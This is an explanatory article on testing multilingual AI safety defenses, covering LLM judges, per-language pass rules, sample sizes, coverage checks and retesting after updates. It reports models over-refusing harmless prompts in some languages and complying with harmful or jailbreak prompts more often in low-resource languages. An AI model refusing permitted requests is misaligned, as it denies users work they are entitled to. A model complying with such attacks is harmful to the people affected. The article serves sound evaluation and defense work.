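A judge's performance in one language is a poor guide to its performance in another. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) compared judges in four languages and found that the best judge in one language was not necessarily the best in another. General language ability didn't predict judging skill either, as the model that scored highest on a Korean knowledge test was the worst judge of safety in Korean. Using several judges helps less than one might expect because they can share a blind spot. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* also warns that judges with different ideas of safety may only add noise.

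Testers can have the judge read each response in the original language or in English translation. Translation lets them use a judge that is strong only in English, but a translator may tidy up gibberish, soften a dangerous instruction or erase a switch between languages. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), which measures the downsides of safety training for models in different languages, tested both methods. Translating the responses into English left the average result essentially unchanged, while the two methods' scores for individual items correlated at about 0.8. Either method could therefore be used to measure an average, but they would give a developer somewhat different lists of failures.

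*Command A* (2025), a paper on a language model for businesses, tried both methods on a development set and kept whichever worked better for each language, so the judge reads some languages in translation and others in the original. A tester can do the same with the human-labeled responses, as long as the people who label them read the originals. The final error rates should come from responses that weren't used to choose the method.

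At least two fluent speakers per language should label some of the same responses, without seeing the judge's verdict, the model's name or each other's labels. If they often disagree, the instructions should be revised before anyone attributes errors to the judge. The sample should include responses the judge marked safe, because any harmful responses it missed will be among them. The test report can then give, for each language, the four shares, the number of human labels and the judge's sensitivity and specificity, figures that anyone setting a pass mark will need.

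## Setting a pass mark for each language

The simplest way to turn a suite's counts for each language into a decision is to pool all the items into one score and compare it with one pass mark. However, a large share of English items can then outweigh every other language.

Take an invented suite with 9,100 English attacks and 100 in each of nine other languages. A filter blocks 98% of the English attacks and 60% of the others. Its pooled block rate is

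(9,100 × 98% + 900 × 60%) ÷ 10,000 = (8,918 + 540) ÷ 10,000 = 94.6%.

That score would clear a pass mark of 90%, but the average over the ten languages is 63.8%, and the filter lets 40% of attacks through in nine of them.

Real filters can have even wider gaps. Mustafa and Wu cite results from RabakBench, a benchmark built for Singapore. The filter WildGuard had an F1 of 78.89% on Singlish, the local English-based creole, but 2.32% on Tamil. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails fell from 66.50% on Singlish to 0.06% on Chinese. Bedrock's Classic tier doesn't list Chinese as a supported language, so that result may depend on which tier the benchmark used.

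### Four pass rules

The table applies four possible rules to the same suite. Filter A is the one above, and the other three are also invented.

| Filter | English block rate | Block rate in the nine other languages | Pooled score | Average over languages | Worst language | Largest gap from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 60% in all nine | 94.6% | 63.8% | 60% | 38 points |
| B | 98% | 97% in eight, 40% in one | 97.3% | 91.4% | 40% | 58 points |
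| C | 70% | 70% in all nine | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70% | 0 points |
| D | 93% | 91% in all nine | 92.8% | 91.2% | 91% | 2 points |

A pooled score rewards work on English. Raising one of the other languages from 60% to 100% would add only 0.4 points to filter A's score, and raising English by less than half a point would add as much.

An **average over languages** gives each language equal weight, but strong results in some languages can still make up for a weak result in another. Filter B scores slightly better than filter D, even though an attacker who finds B's weak language will succeed 60% of the time.

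A **worst-language rule** rewards fixing the weakest language. In *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?*, Choudhury and Deshpande (2021) recommend a similar principle for choosing between multilingual models. They take it from the philosopher John Rawls, who judged social arrangements by how the worst-off fare. A good overall score can't replace this check. In *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Hu, Vulić and Korhonen (2025) compared 13 model variants on 11 datasets and found that better overall performance doesn't necessarily mean fairer performance across languages.

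However, the raw worst score is sensitive to chance. If a filter truly blocks 95% of attacks in each of ten languages, and the suite has 100 attacks per language, the lowest of the ten scores will average about 91%. Adding languages lowers that average further, so a vendor who tests more widely looks worse. A fixed floor that each language must meet, with an allowance for sampling error, avoids this penalty.

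**Language parity** requires each language to come within a stated margin of a reference language, usually English. Filter C meets this requirement perfectly, even though it lets through 30% of attacks in every language. A developer could also close a gap by making the English defense worse. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this "levelling down" and proposes minimum rates for every group instead, because nobody can meet a minimum by harming a group that is doing better. A parity rule therefore also needs a minimum that every language must meet.

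English can also be a poor reference. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Grok gave unsafe responses more often in English (22.0%) than in Bengali (12.3%). With a five-point margin, its Bengali rate could more than double, to 27%, and still count as parity. They also refitted their statistical model with each of the nine other languages as the reference and compared which 100 prompts had the largest language gaps under each one. On average, the lists for two references shared only about 55 prompts, so anyone using gaps to decide what to fix should check more than one reference.

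The most useful rule sets a minimum block rate, a maximum gap from English, and a limit on false alarms for each language. Testers should fix all three, and the items they apply to, before seeing any results. In the 79-language study, changing the denominator alone reordered nine of the ten models.

### How many attacks each language needs

Suppose a filter blocks all 100 Turkish attacks in a suite. If its true failure rate were 3%, it would do this just under 5% of the time (0.97^100 = 4.8%), so the result narrowly rules out a rate of 3% at 95% confidence. It can't rule out 2%, because a filter with that failure rate would block all 100 about 13% of the time. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a paper on small medical trials, gives the exact upper limit when a test finds no failures:

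upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3 ÷ n.

If a defense blocks all 100 attacks in a test, the upper limit on its failure rate is 2.95%, at 95% confidence. Dividing three by the number of attacks gives nearly the same limit, a shortcut medical researchers call the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety evidence, notes that the rule also applies to subgroups. If a defense blocks all of 1,000 attacks spread evenly over ten languages, the results support a failure rate below 0.3% overall but only below 3% in any one language.

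*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that a count of zero also depends on how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. In an AI test, the limit would be too low if the model judge missed harmful answers.

Most defenses let some attacks through, which raises the number of items required. The table gives the smallest slice that can show a block rate above 95% or 90%, again at 95% confidence.

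| Attacks that got through | Attacks needed to show a block rate above 95% | Attacks needed to show a block rate above 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 29 |
| 1 | 93 | 46 |
| 2 | 124 | 61 |
| 5 | 208 | 103 |

A good filter can easily miss a target like this through bad luck. With 100 Turkish attacks and a floor of 90%, a filter passes only if it lets through no more than four. A filter that truly blocks 95% of attacks has only a 44% chance of passing. With 235 attacks, its chance rises to about 87%. If a slice neither clears the floor nor clearly falls below it, the result is undecided and the tester should add items.

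Testing parity takes more items than testing a floor, because the English rate is uncertain as well. The usual method is a non-inferiority test, which asks whether the data can rule out a gap as large as the margin. Suppose the margin is five points and the filter truly blocks 95% of attacks in both languages. The number of attacks needed in each is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 235.

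The 1.645 limits the chance of passing a filter with a true gap of five points to 5%. The 0.842 gives a filter with no gap an 80% chance of passing (the test's power). The answer changes sharply with the assumptions.

| True block rate in English | True block rate in the other language | Margin | Attacks needed in each language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 10 points | 60 |
| 95% | 95% | 5 points | 235 |
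| 95% | 95% | 3 points | 650 |
| 95% | 93% | 5 points | 770 |
| 80% | 80% | 5 points | 790 |

The fourth row matters most in practice because few defenses perform identically in two languages. A filter that is two points worse in Turkish is well within the margin, but proving it takes more than three times as many attacks as it would if the filter performed identically in both languages.

Small margins are hard to meet in other fields too. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) tested whether compressed coding models stayed within three points of less compressed versions on 542 tasks. Two of the three reported model sizes narrowly missed the significance threshold, with adjusted p-values of 0.051.

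A small test may be unable to detect a gap between languages, yet testers sometimes treat "no significant difference" as proof of parity. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, Qwen2.5-7B refused 91% of harmful requests in English and 86% in Persian. The five-point drop was not statistically significant with about 100 matched requests, but it would be wrong to report it as parity.

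The opposite mistake is to treat any statistically significant difference between languages as a failure. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of English and Korean puzzles, found significant differences for four models on 900 matched items. None of these differences exceeded 4.8 points, and all 12 models in the comparison met the benchmark's ten-point margin.

When a language's test set is too small to show whether a filter meets the pass mark, the tester can report the smallest margin the data support. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) reported such margins for comparisons that would have needed test sets four to seven times larger to be conclusive. A buyer learns more about a filter's performance in Somali from "within 12 points of English" than from "inconclusive."

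All these figures assume that each item is independent evidence. Items that share a source tend to succeed or fail together. *How I Aligned Your Model*, for instance, generates up to 15 harmful variants of each original request in each language. Suppose a slice has 300 attacks made from 20 originals, 15 from each, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.3 (invented numbers). The slice then carries about as much information as

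300 ÷ (1 + 14 × 0.3) = 58 independent attacks.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger dealt with this by resampling whole agent sessions instead of single steps when they calculated their margins of error. Repeated runs of one prompt raise the same issue, because ten runs of 30 prompts don't amount to 300 independent attacks. Repeated runs are still worth doing, since Zhang and colleagues found that models' answers vary more from run to run in low-resource languages.

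### Passing in every language at once

A rule that requires a defense to pass in every language doesn't need the stricter threshold that researchers usually set for each test when they run many. They tighten the threshold because the chance of a false finding grows with the number of tests. Here, the error to guard against is approving a defense that is inadequate in at least one language. Such a defense would have to pass the test in that language, and the chance of that is at most 5%, however many other languages the suite contains.

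The correction is necessary if the vendor may advertise whichever languages the filter happened to pass in. Suppose a filter is exactly at the failure limit in 20 languages and so has a 5% chance of passing in each. It will pass in one of them on average, and if the tests are independent, it has a 64% chance of passing in at least one (1 − 0.95^20).

The difficulty with requiring every language to pass is that good defenses often fail. Take a filter that performs equally well in English and ten other languages, with each test giving it an 80% chance of passing. If the tests are independent, its chance of passing all ten is

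0.8^10 ≈ 11%.

Comparing all ten languages with the same English sample makes their results correlated, so a filter that works equally well in every language has a higher chance of passing, roughly 40%. Adding a false-alarm test for each language lowers that chance again.

Retesting until the filter passes would defeat the purpose, because a bad filter would eventually pass too. A more powerful test would be better, and the most direct way to get one is to use larger slices. To have an 80% chance of passing ten independent tests, a filter needs about a 98% chance of passing each, which takes roughly 510 attacks per language instead of 235.

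Extra English items also help and are usually the cheapest to obtain. A large English sample gives a very precise estimate of the English rate, so only the other language's rate adds much error.

Matched requests, where each attack appears in both languages, also reduce the error. Difficult requests that get through in both English and Turkish cancel out of the comparison, so only requests with different results count. In the table, 6% of matched requests have different results in the two languages, half in each direction. All the figures assume a true block rate of 95% in every language and a five-point margin.

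| Design | Attacks per language for an 80% chance on one test | Attacks per language for an 80% chance on all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests, with the same number in English | 235 | 510 |
| Different requests, with 2,000 in English | 125 | 290 |
| Matched requests | 150 | 320 |

Matching doesn't help if failures in the two languages are unrelated, and mistranslations make it less useful by adding differences between the two versions. Native items with no English counterpart can't be matched, so a tester can apply the floor to them and check parity only on the translated part of the suite.

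### False alarms as a condition of passing

A defense that blocks every message in a language would meet any minimum block rate for attacks. Its block rate should therefore count toward a pass only if its false-alarm rate in the same language stays below the maximum allowed.

Some defenses do come close to blocking everything in a language. Mustafa and Wu cite a study of filters based on perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model. These filters rely on attacks looking unusual, but ordinary writing also looks unusual in a language that was rare in the model's training data. The filters blocked 87.1% of harmless Bengali queries and 97.9% of harmless queries that mixed languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a related shortcut in trained filters, where a non-Latin script alone raises the "unsafe" score.

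Refusal training can have the same side effect. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, Qwen2.5-7B refused 6.4% of safe prompts in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in each of 11 other languages. Its refusals of unsafe prompts stayed largely stable, so a test with only attacks would have mostly missed the problem. Llama-3.1-8B had the opposite problem. It refused 97.5% of unsafe prompts in English but 69.5% in Turkish. If safe and unsafe prompts are pooled into one score, the two models could score similarly even though their faults are opposite.

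Demirkiran and Ernstberger found extra false alarms in medium-sized agent filters, but no filter with 12 billion parameters or more caught significantly fewer attacks, so tests that contain only attacks would also have missed this problem.

A model can resist attacks without often refusing harmless prompts. *How I Aligned Your Model* measured both behaviors on the same templates, averaged over 60 languages. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-27B each gave unsafe answers to 0.4% of translated attacks, but GPT-OSS refused 31.8% of the harmless prompts, while Qwen refused 3.5%. The exact false-alarm rates are uncertain because human reviewers questioned roughly a third of the "harmless" labels. But both models faced the same prompts, so doubtful labels alone can't explain why GPT-OSS refused about nine times as many.

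The ceiling on refusals of harmless prompts should limit both the absolute rate and the gap from English. In *TukaBench* (2026), models often refused nearly half of the harmless prompts across English and six African languages. A rule that limited only the gap could pass such a model, because its refusal rate is high in English too. The languages differed more clearly in irrelevant or incoherent answers, which were more common in the African languages. These answers need a separate limit, or a model could meet the ceiling on refusals by giving incoherent answers instead.

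Each language also needs its own ceiling on wrongful refusals, because an average over languages can hide a high rate in one of them. *IndicJR* (2026), which tests jailbreaks in South Asian languages, found that wrongful refusals clustered in particular combinations of model and language. In some of these refusals, the model claimed that the user had supplied no input, and some were in English although the prompt was not.

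Testers should compare error rates rather than raw counts. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports 1,482 false alarms and 360 misses for its multilingual filter on 29,053 responses in 17 languages. The filter wrongly flagged about 6% of the safe responses and missed about 7% of the unsafe ones. These rates are close, even though there were about four times as many false alarms as misses, because only 16.6% of the responses were unsafe.

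Harmless slices need to be about as large as attack slices. To show a false-alarm rate below 5%, a tester needs 59 harmless items with no false alarms, or 93 with one. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* had 50 usable harmless items, too few to establish whether the effects it studied were specific to harmful requests. Even with no false alarms on 50 items, the true rate could be as high as nearly 6%.

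### The case against strict parity

The most common objection is cost, since good test items in many languages can be expensive. Mustafa and Wu report that one 28-language benchmark paid professional translators between $19 and $54 an hour, and that a hate-speech dataset for 15 African languages required more than 20 institutions. A small vendor can't organize work on that scale for every release.

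Translation now costs little. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* projected a cost of about $97, before repairs, to translate its whole collection into 11 languages, or roughly 23,000 translations. Human checking is the larger expense. If a fluent speaker spends two minutes on each of 500 items, the work takes about 17 hours and costs $320 to $900 per language at the rates above. Labeling the responses costs more, and native items cost more still. These sums are manageable for a handful of main languages but not for a hundred, which is a reason to require parity only for languages a product claims to support.

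The objection about delay is stronger, because a parity rule can block an update that helps everyone. Suppose a new version of a filter raises the block rate from 90% to 97% in English and from 85% to 88% in Hausa (invented numbers). The gap grows from five points to nine, so a rule allowing a five-point gap would reject the update and leave Hausa speakers with the weaker version. For updates to a product already in use, a better rule is that no language may get worse by more than a small margin. The vendor can then release the update, publish the Hausa gap and commit to a date for closing it. A first release replaces no earlier version, so the full parity rule can apply.

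Strict parity may also lead vendors to drop languages. A vendor that can't meet the margin in Hausa can remove Hausa from its list of supported languages and pass. The underlying model still understands Hausa, so attackers can still use it, while ordinary users lose any promise of protection. Certifiers can remove much of this incentive by applying the parity margin only to languages the vendor claims to support, but the floor to every language the model understands. A vendor that dropped Hausa could still meet the floor by blocking all Hausa messages, but it would then fail the false-alarm test in Hausa.

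## Making the suite fail when a language is missing

A pass mark for Hausa has no effect if the Hausa items never run. The Hausa file may be missing, or a tester may have left the language out to save time. Either way, a suite that reports only the failures it finds will report none for Hausa.

### The coverage file

A coverage file lists every language and script that the suite must include, with the minimum number of attacks and harmless inputs for each. It has to be separate from the test items, because if the test program took its list of languages from the data files it found, deleting the Hausa file would also remove the requirement to test Hausa.

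At the end of a run, the program compares the coverage file with the number of responses it scored. It counts them after the run because some items may time out or come back from the model judge without a label. The table shows an invented run with a minimum block rate of 90%. A real report would also have the same columns for harmless inputs.

| Language and script | Attacks required | Attacks scored | Attacks blocked | Result |
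|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 200 | 200 | 192 | Pass |
| Turkish | 200 | 200 | 150 | Fail |
| Hindi, Devanagari | 200 | 90 | 87 | Undecided |
| Hindi, Latin letters | 200 | 0 | – | Not tested |

The whole run fails unless every row is a pass. Blocking 87 of 90 attacks isn't enough for a pass when another 110 are missing, because the missing ones may have been harder, for instance if the longest prompts timed out. A short slice can still produce a "fail", since 90 attacks are enough to reveal a filter that blocks only half of them. Reporting "fail" and "not tested" separately also helps the developer see whether to repair the defense or find the missing items.

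The certificate should reproduce these rows and give the version tested and the date. It should also state separately who wrote each slice and who reviewed it, as Onuoha and colleagues do in their audit.

Published safety results often give less detail. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), a model card, compares the model's safety with its predecessor's. It reports a single change of +0.11% for "Multilingual Safety" and doesn't name the languages. A pooled figure could hide a much larger decline in one language.

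### Precedents in multilingual software

Software developers have long had to show that one program works in many languages. The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard for encoding the world's scripts, publishes test files for this purpose. One tests normalization, which converts different encodings of the same character into a standard form. According to a comment in the source code of the programming language Go, each line of the file contains a string and the four forms that correct software must produce from it. For sorting, Unicode provides lists of strings in the correct order. A test program compares each string with the one before it, and any error means the software does not comply.

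In code from Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser, the normalization test looks for Unicode's file in several folders and reports an error if it can't open the file. Go's version skips the test unless the developer has switched on the long tests. Skipping a slow test is reasonable during daily work, but a safety suite should then report "not tested". Unicode's sorting instructions also allow some programs to leave out one kind of line. A coverage file can likewise list each permitted omission and the reason for it.

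Pseudolocalization is a way to test for language problems before any translation exists. Android Developers' *Test your app with pseudolocales* describes how software automatically alters an app's English messages while keeping them readable to English speakers. If a message stays unaltered, translators would not be able to reach it. Microsoft defines three artificial locales for this purpose in Windows, including a mirrored one and an East Asian one.

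A safety tester can borrow the idea by adding an invented language to the coverage file, with a few harmless items in several scripts. If the items arrive garbled, or the final report has no row for the invented language, the test program could also garble or omit a real language such as Thai. This checks the test program, not the defense. Even for ordinary software, Microsoft's *Testing localizability* warns that pseudolocalization can't be guaranteed to cover every issue, because every language is different.

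Safety tests are harder to score than Unicode tests, where a normalized string is either right or wrong and the result is the same on every run. One harmful answer in Turkish doesn't prove that a defense fails in Turkish, because the pass mark allows some failures, the model may answer differently next time, and fluent speakers may disagree about what counts as harmful. A coverage file can therefore ensure that a test took place in Turkish, but not that its result is correct.

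### Testing the suite with a crippled defense

Mutation testing, which Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward described in 1978, checks a program's tests instead of the program. A developer copies the program, adds a small fault to the copy, such as a minus sign in place of a plus, and runs the tests on it. If the tests still pass, they would also miss a real fault of that kind.

To check language coverage, the tester replaces the defense with a version that works only in English and confirms that the suite rejects it. If the defense is a filter, this only requires a short program in front of it that identifies the language of each message, sends English to the filter and lets everything else through. The program should identify the language from the text, not from the suite's labels. If someone had saved English items under "Swahili" by mistake, the English-only version would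 still block them, and the unexpected pass in Swahili would expose the error.

A tester can't switch off refusal training for one language, because it is part of the model. The tester can instead store answers that fluent speakers of each language have labeled harmful, then give them to the scorer in place of the model's own. If the suite still reports a pass in Swahili, the scorer can't detect harmful answers in that language.

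The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an old suite has 950 attacks in English, 25 in Turkish and 25 in Swahili, and requires a block rate of 90% pooled across languages. A new suite has 200 attacks and 200 harmless inputs in each language, and requires a block rate above 90% and a false-alarm rate below 5% in every language, both at 95% confidence. The unmodified filter blocks 96% of attacks and 2% of harmless inputs in all three languages.

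| Version of the filter | Old suite | New suite, English | New suite, Turkish | New suite, Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 96.0%, pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Works only in English | 91.2%, pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Lets everything through in Swahili | 93.6%, pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Blocks everything in Swahili | 96.1%, pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The old suite passes all three crippled versions and scores one of them higher than the working filter. The new suite rejects all three and shows which language caused each failure.

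Testing the suite with the English-only version is not enough, because the run would fail on Turkish even if the Swahili slice were useless. The tester needs a separate version for each language, crippled only in that language. A complete breakdown is also easier to detect than a partial one. If a filter blocks 80% of Swahili attacks, a suite that uses 25 Swahili attacks and simply compares the result with a 90% threshold would pass it about 10% of the time. With 200 attacks and the new suite's allowance for sampling error, the filter would almost never pass.

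### Fixes that work in English

Even results from a suite with full coverage go out of date when the developer changes the defense. Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026) warn in *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* that safety patches may work as "English-only upgrades". Testers who rerun only the English items after a fix could therefore miss failures in other languages.

The experiment behind that warning concerned facts rather than safety. In *Breaking Boundaries*, Banerjee, Halder and colleagues (2024) edited individual facts in small language models and checked whether the new answers appeared in other languages. With one editing method, 48% of edits made in Tamil worked when tested in Tamil, compared with 1% of edits made in English. With another method, edits made in English worked far better in Hindi than edits made in Hindi itself. Both results come from older models, and editing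 a fact is quite different from training a model to refuse.

In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) took two Llama 3.1 models whose refusals other developers had disabled and trained them to refuse again, using either English examples or examples in 12 European languages. The table gives attack success rates on 1,400 harmful prompts per language.

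| Model and training | English | Slovenian | Average of six lower-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, refusals disabled | 81.1% | 73.3% | 68.7% |
| 70B, retrained in English | 0.05% | 19.8% | 9.1% |
| 70B, retrained in 12 languages | 0.0% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| 8B, refusals disabled | 74.7% | 58.2% | 59.0% |
| 8B, retrained in English | 0.9% | 2.1% | 3.3% |
| 8B, retrained in 12 languages | 1.2% | 1.8% | 6.0% |

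If the larger model had been retested only in English, the repair would have looked almost perfect, but one Slovenian attack in five still succeeded. Training in 12 languages fixed this, though it also used 12 times as many examples, so the variety of languages may not be the only reason it worked. In the smaller model, English training carried over well to other languages, but the share of answers in the user's language fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian prompts.

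Another kind of fix trains a model to forget dangerous or private information. In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) removed facts in one language and tested 173 other combinations of language and script. Depending on the method, the removal was at least 90% complete in only 18% to 71% of them. After they removed one fact using Hindi questions in Latin letters, the model's probability of giving the right answer when asked in Devanagari fell only from 0.98 to 0.96. Removing the facts in every language did more damage to the model's other knowledge.

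Some fixes do carry over to languages left out of training. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) reports reducing toxic text in such languages. The safety training in *How I Aligned Your Model* improved safety in the languages it left out almost as much as in those it included. *CultureGuard* (2025) found that filters performed comparably in seen and unseen languages, and that most of the gain came from going from two training languages to four. A developer therefore has some reason to hope that a fix will work in Slovenian, but has to run the Slovenian test to find out.

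### Harmless updates that weaken another language

Updates unrelated to safety can also weaken a defense. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned a small multilingual model on 1,800 harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese, much as a business might. A safety classifier then flagged 17.9% of the model's Korean answers to attack prompts, up from 5.2% before the update. They detected no change in English. Korean had looked slightly safer than English before the update, so there was no sign of this problem in the earlier results.

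The rise was about as large when the training data contained no Korean, so retesting only the languages in an update's training data would have missed it. Three native speakers, who didn't know which version had written each answer, confirmed the rise but put it at about 40% to 75% of the classifier's figure. The classifier also flagged more of the updated model's Korean answers to harmless prompts, so it may have reacted partly to a change in style.

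Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) also found, in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, that Gemma-3-4B complied with four times as many harmful prompts in Portuguese after training on harmless Portuguese text. Its compliance in English generally fell after training in other languages, so an English retest could have recorded an improvement. In one Llama model, though, every update raised compliance in English, while only some raised it in the language of the training data. Nobody can tell in advance which of these failures an English test will catch.

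Any change to the model, the filter, the standing instructions or the policy on what counts as harmful should reset every language to "not tested" until the suite has run again. If the policy changes, speakers of each language also have to review the labels. If a vendor hosts the model and may change it without notice, the operator also needs to run the suite on a schedule.

Testers can run a quick check before the full suite. Running about 75 attacks before and after an update gives an 80% chance of detecting a rise like the one the classifier measured in Korean, according to the sample-size formula used for parity tests. If the true rise is only six points, as one of the native speakers found, the same chance requires about 250 attacks.

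### When a language fails

The developer can repair the defense, remove the language from the certified scope, or block the language. Only a repair can give speakers both a working product and a tested defense, but they have to wait for it, and the repaired model may refuse more of their harmless requests. When Nikkumbh and colleagues added five copies of 47 of the model's own earlier refusals to the training data, the rise in Korean shrank, but the model refused more harmless requests. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, safety training substantially increased wrongful refusals in one family of models. A second round of training brought them back down, though not fully in every family.

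Repairing a defense changes it, so the retest has to cover every language. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* cites evidence that adding new languages during fine-tuning can disrupt safety behavior a model has already learned. The retest also needs new test items in the repaired language. If the developer trained on the attacks that the defense failed to stop, a good score on those attacks shows only that the model has learned them.

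Narrowing the certified scope takes little time or effort and makes the certificate accurate, but people who keep using the excluded language still have weaker protection, and attackers can still use that language. A buyer may read the certificate, but these users probably won't, so the product should show them a warning in their language that its safeguards are untested or have failed in that language.

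Blocking a language removes most of the remaining risk by taking the service away from everyone who writes in it. It can also affect speakers of similar languages. Suppose, for illustration, that a service receives 1,000 messages a day in Javanese and 100,000 in Indonesian, and its language detector mistakes 1% of the Indonesian messages for Javanese. Blocking Javanese would then also stop 1,000 Indonesian messages a day, as many as the service receives in Javanese. Messages that mix the two languages would be even harder to classify.

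The block needs its own test, because an attacker may get past the language detector by using an unusual script or switching languages halfway through a message. Even if the block works, the report should mark the language as "blocked", not "pass".
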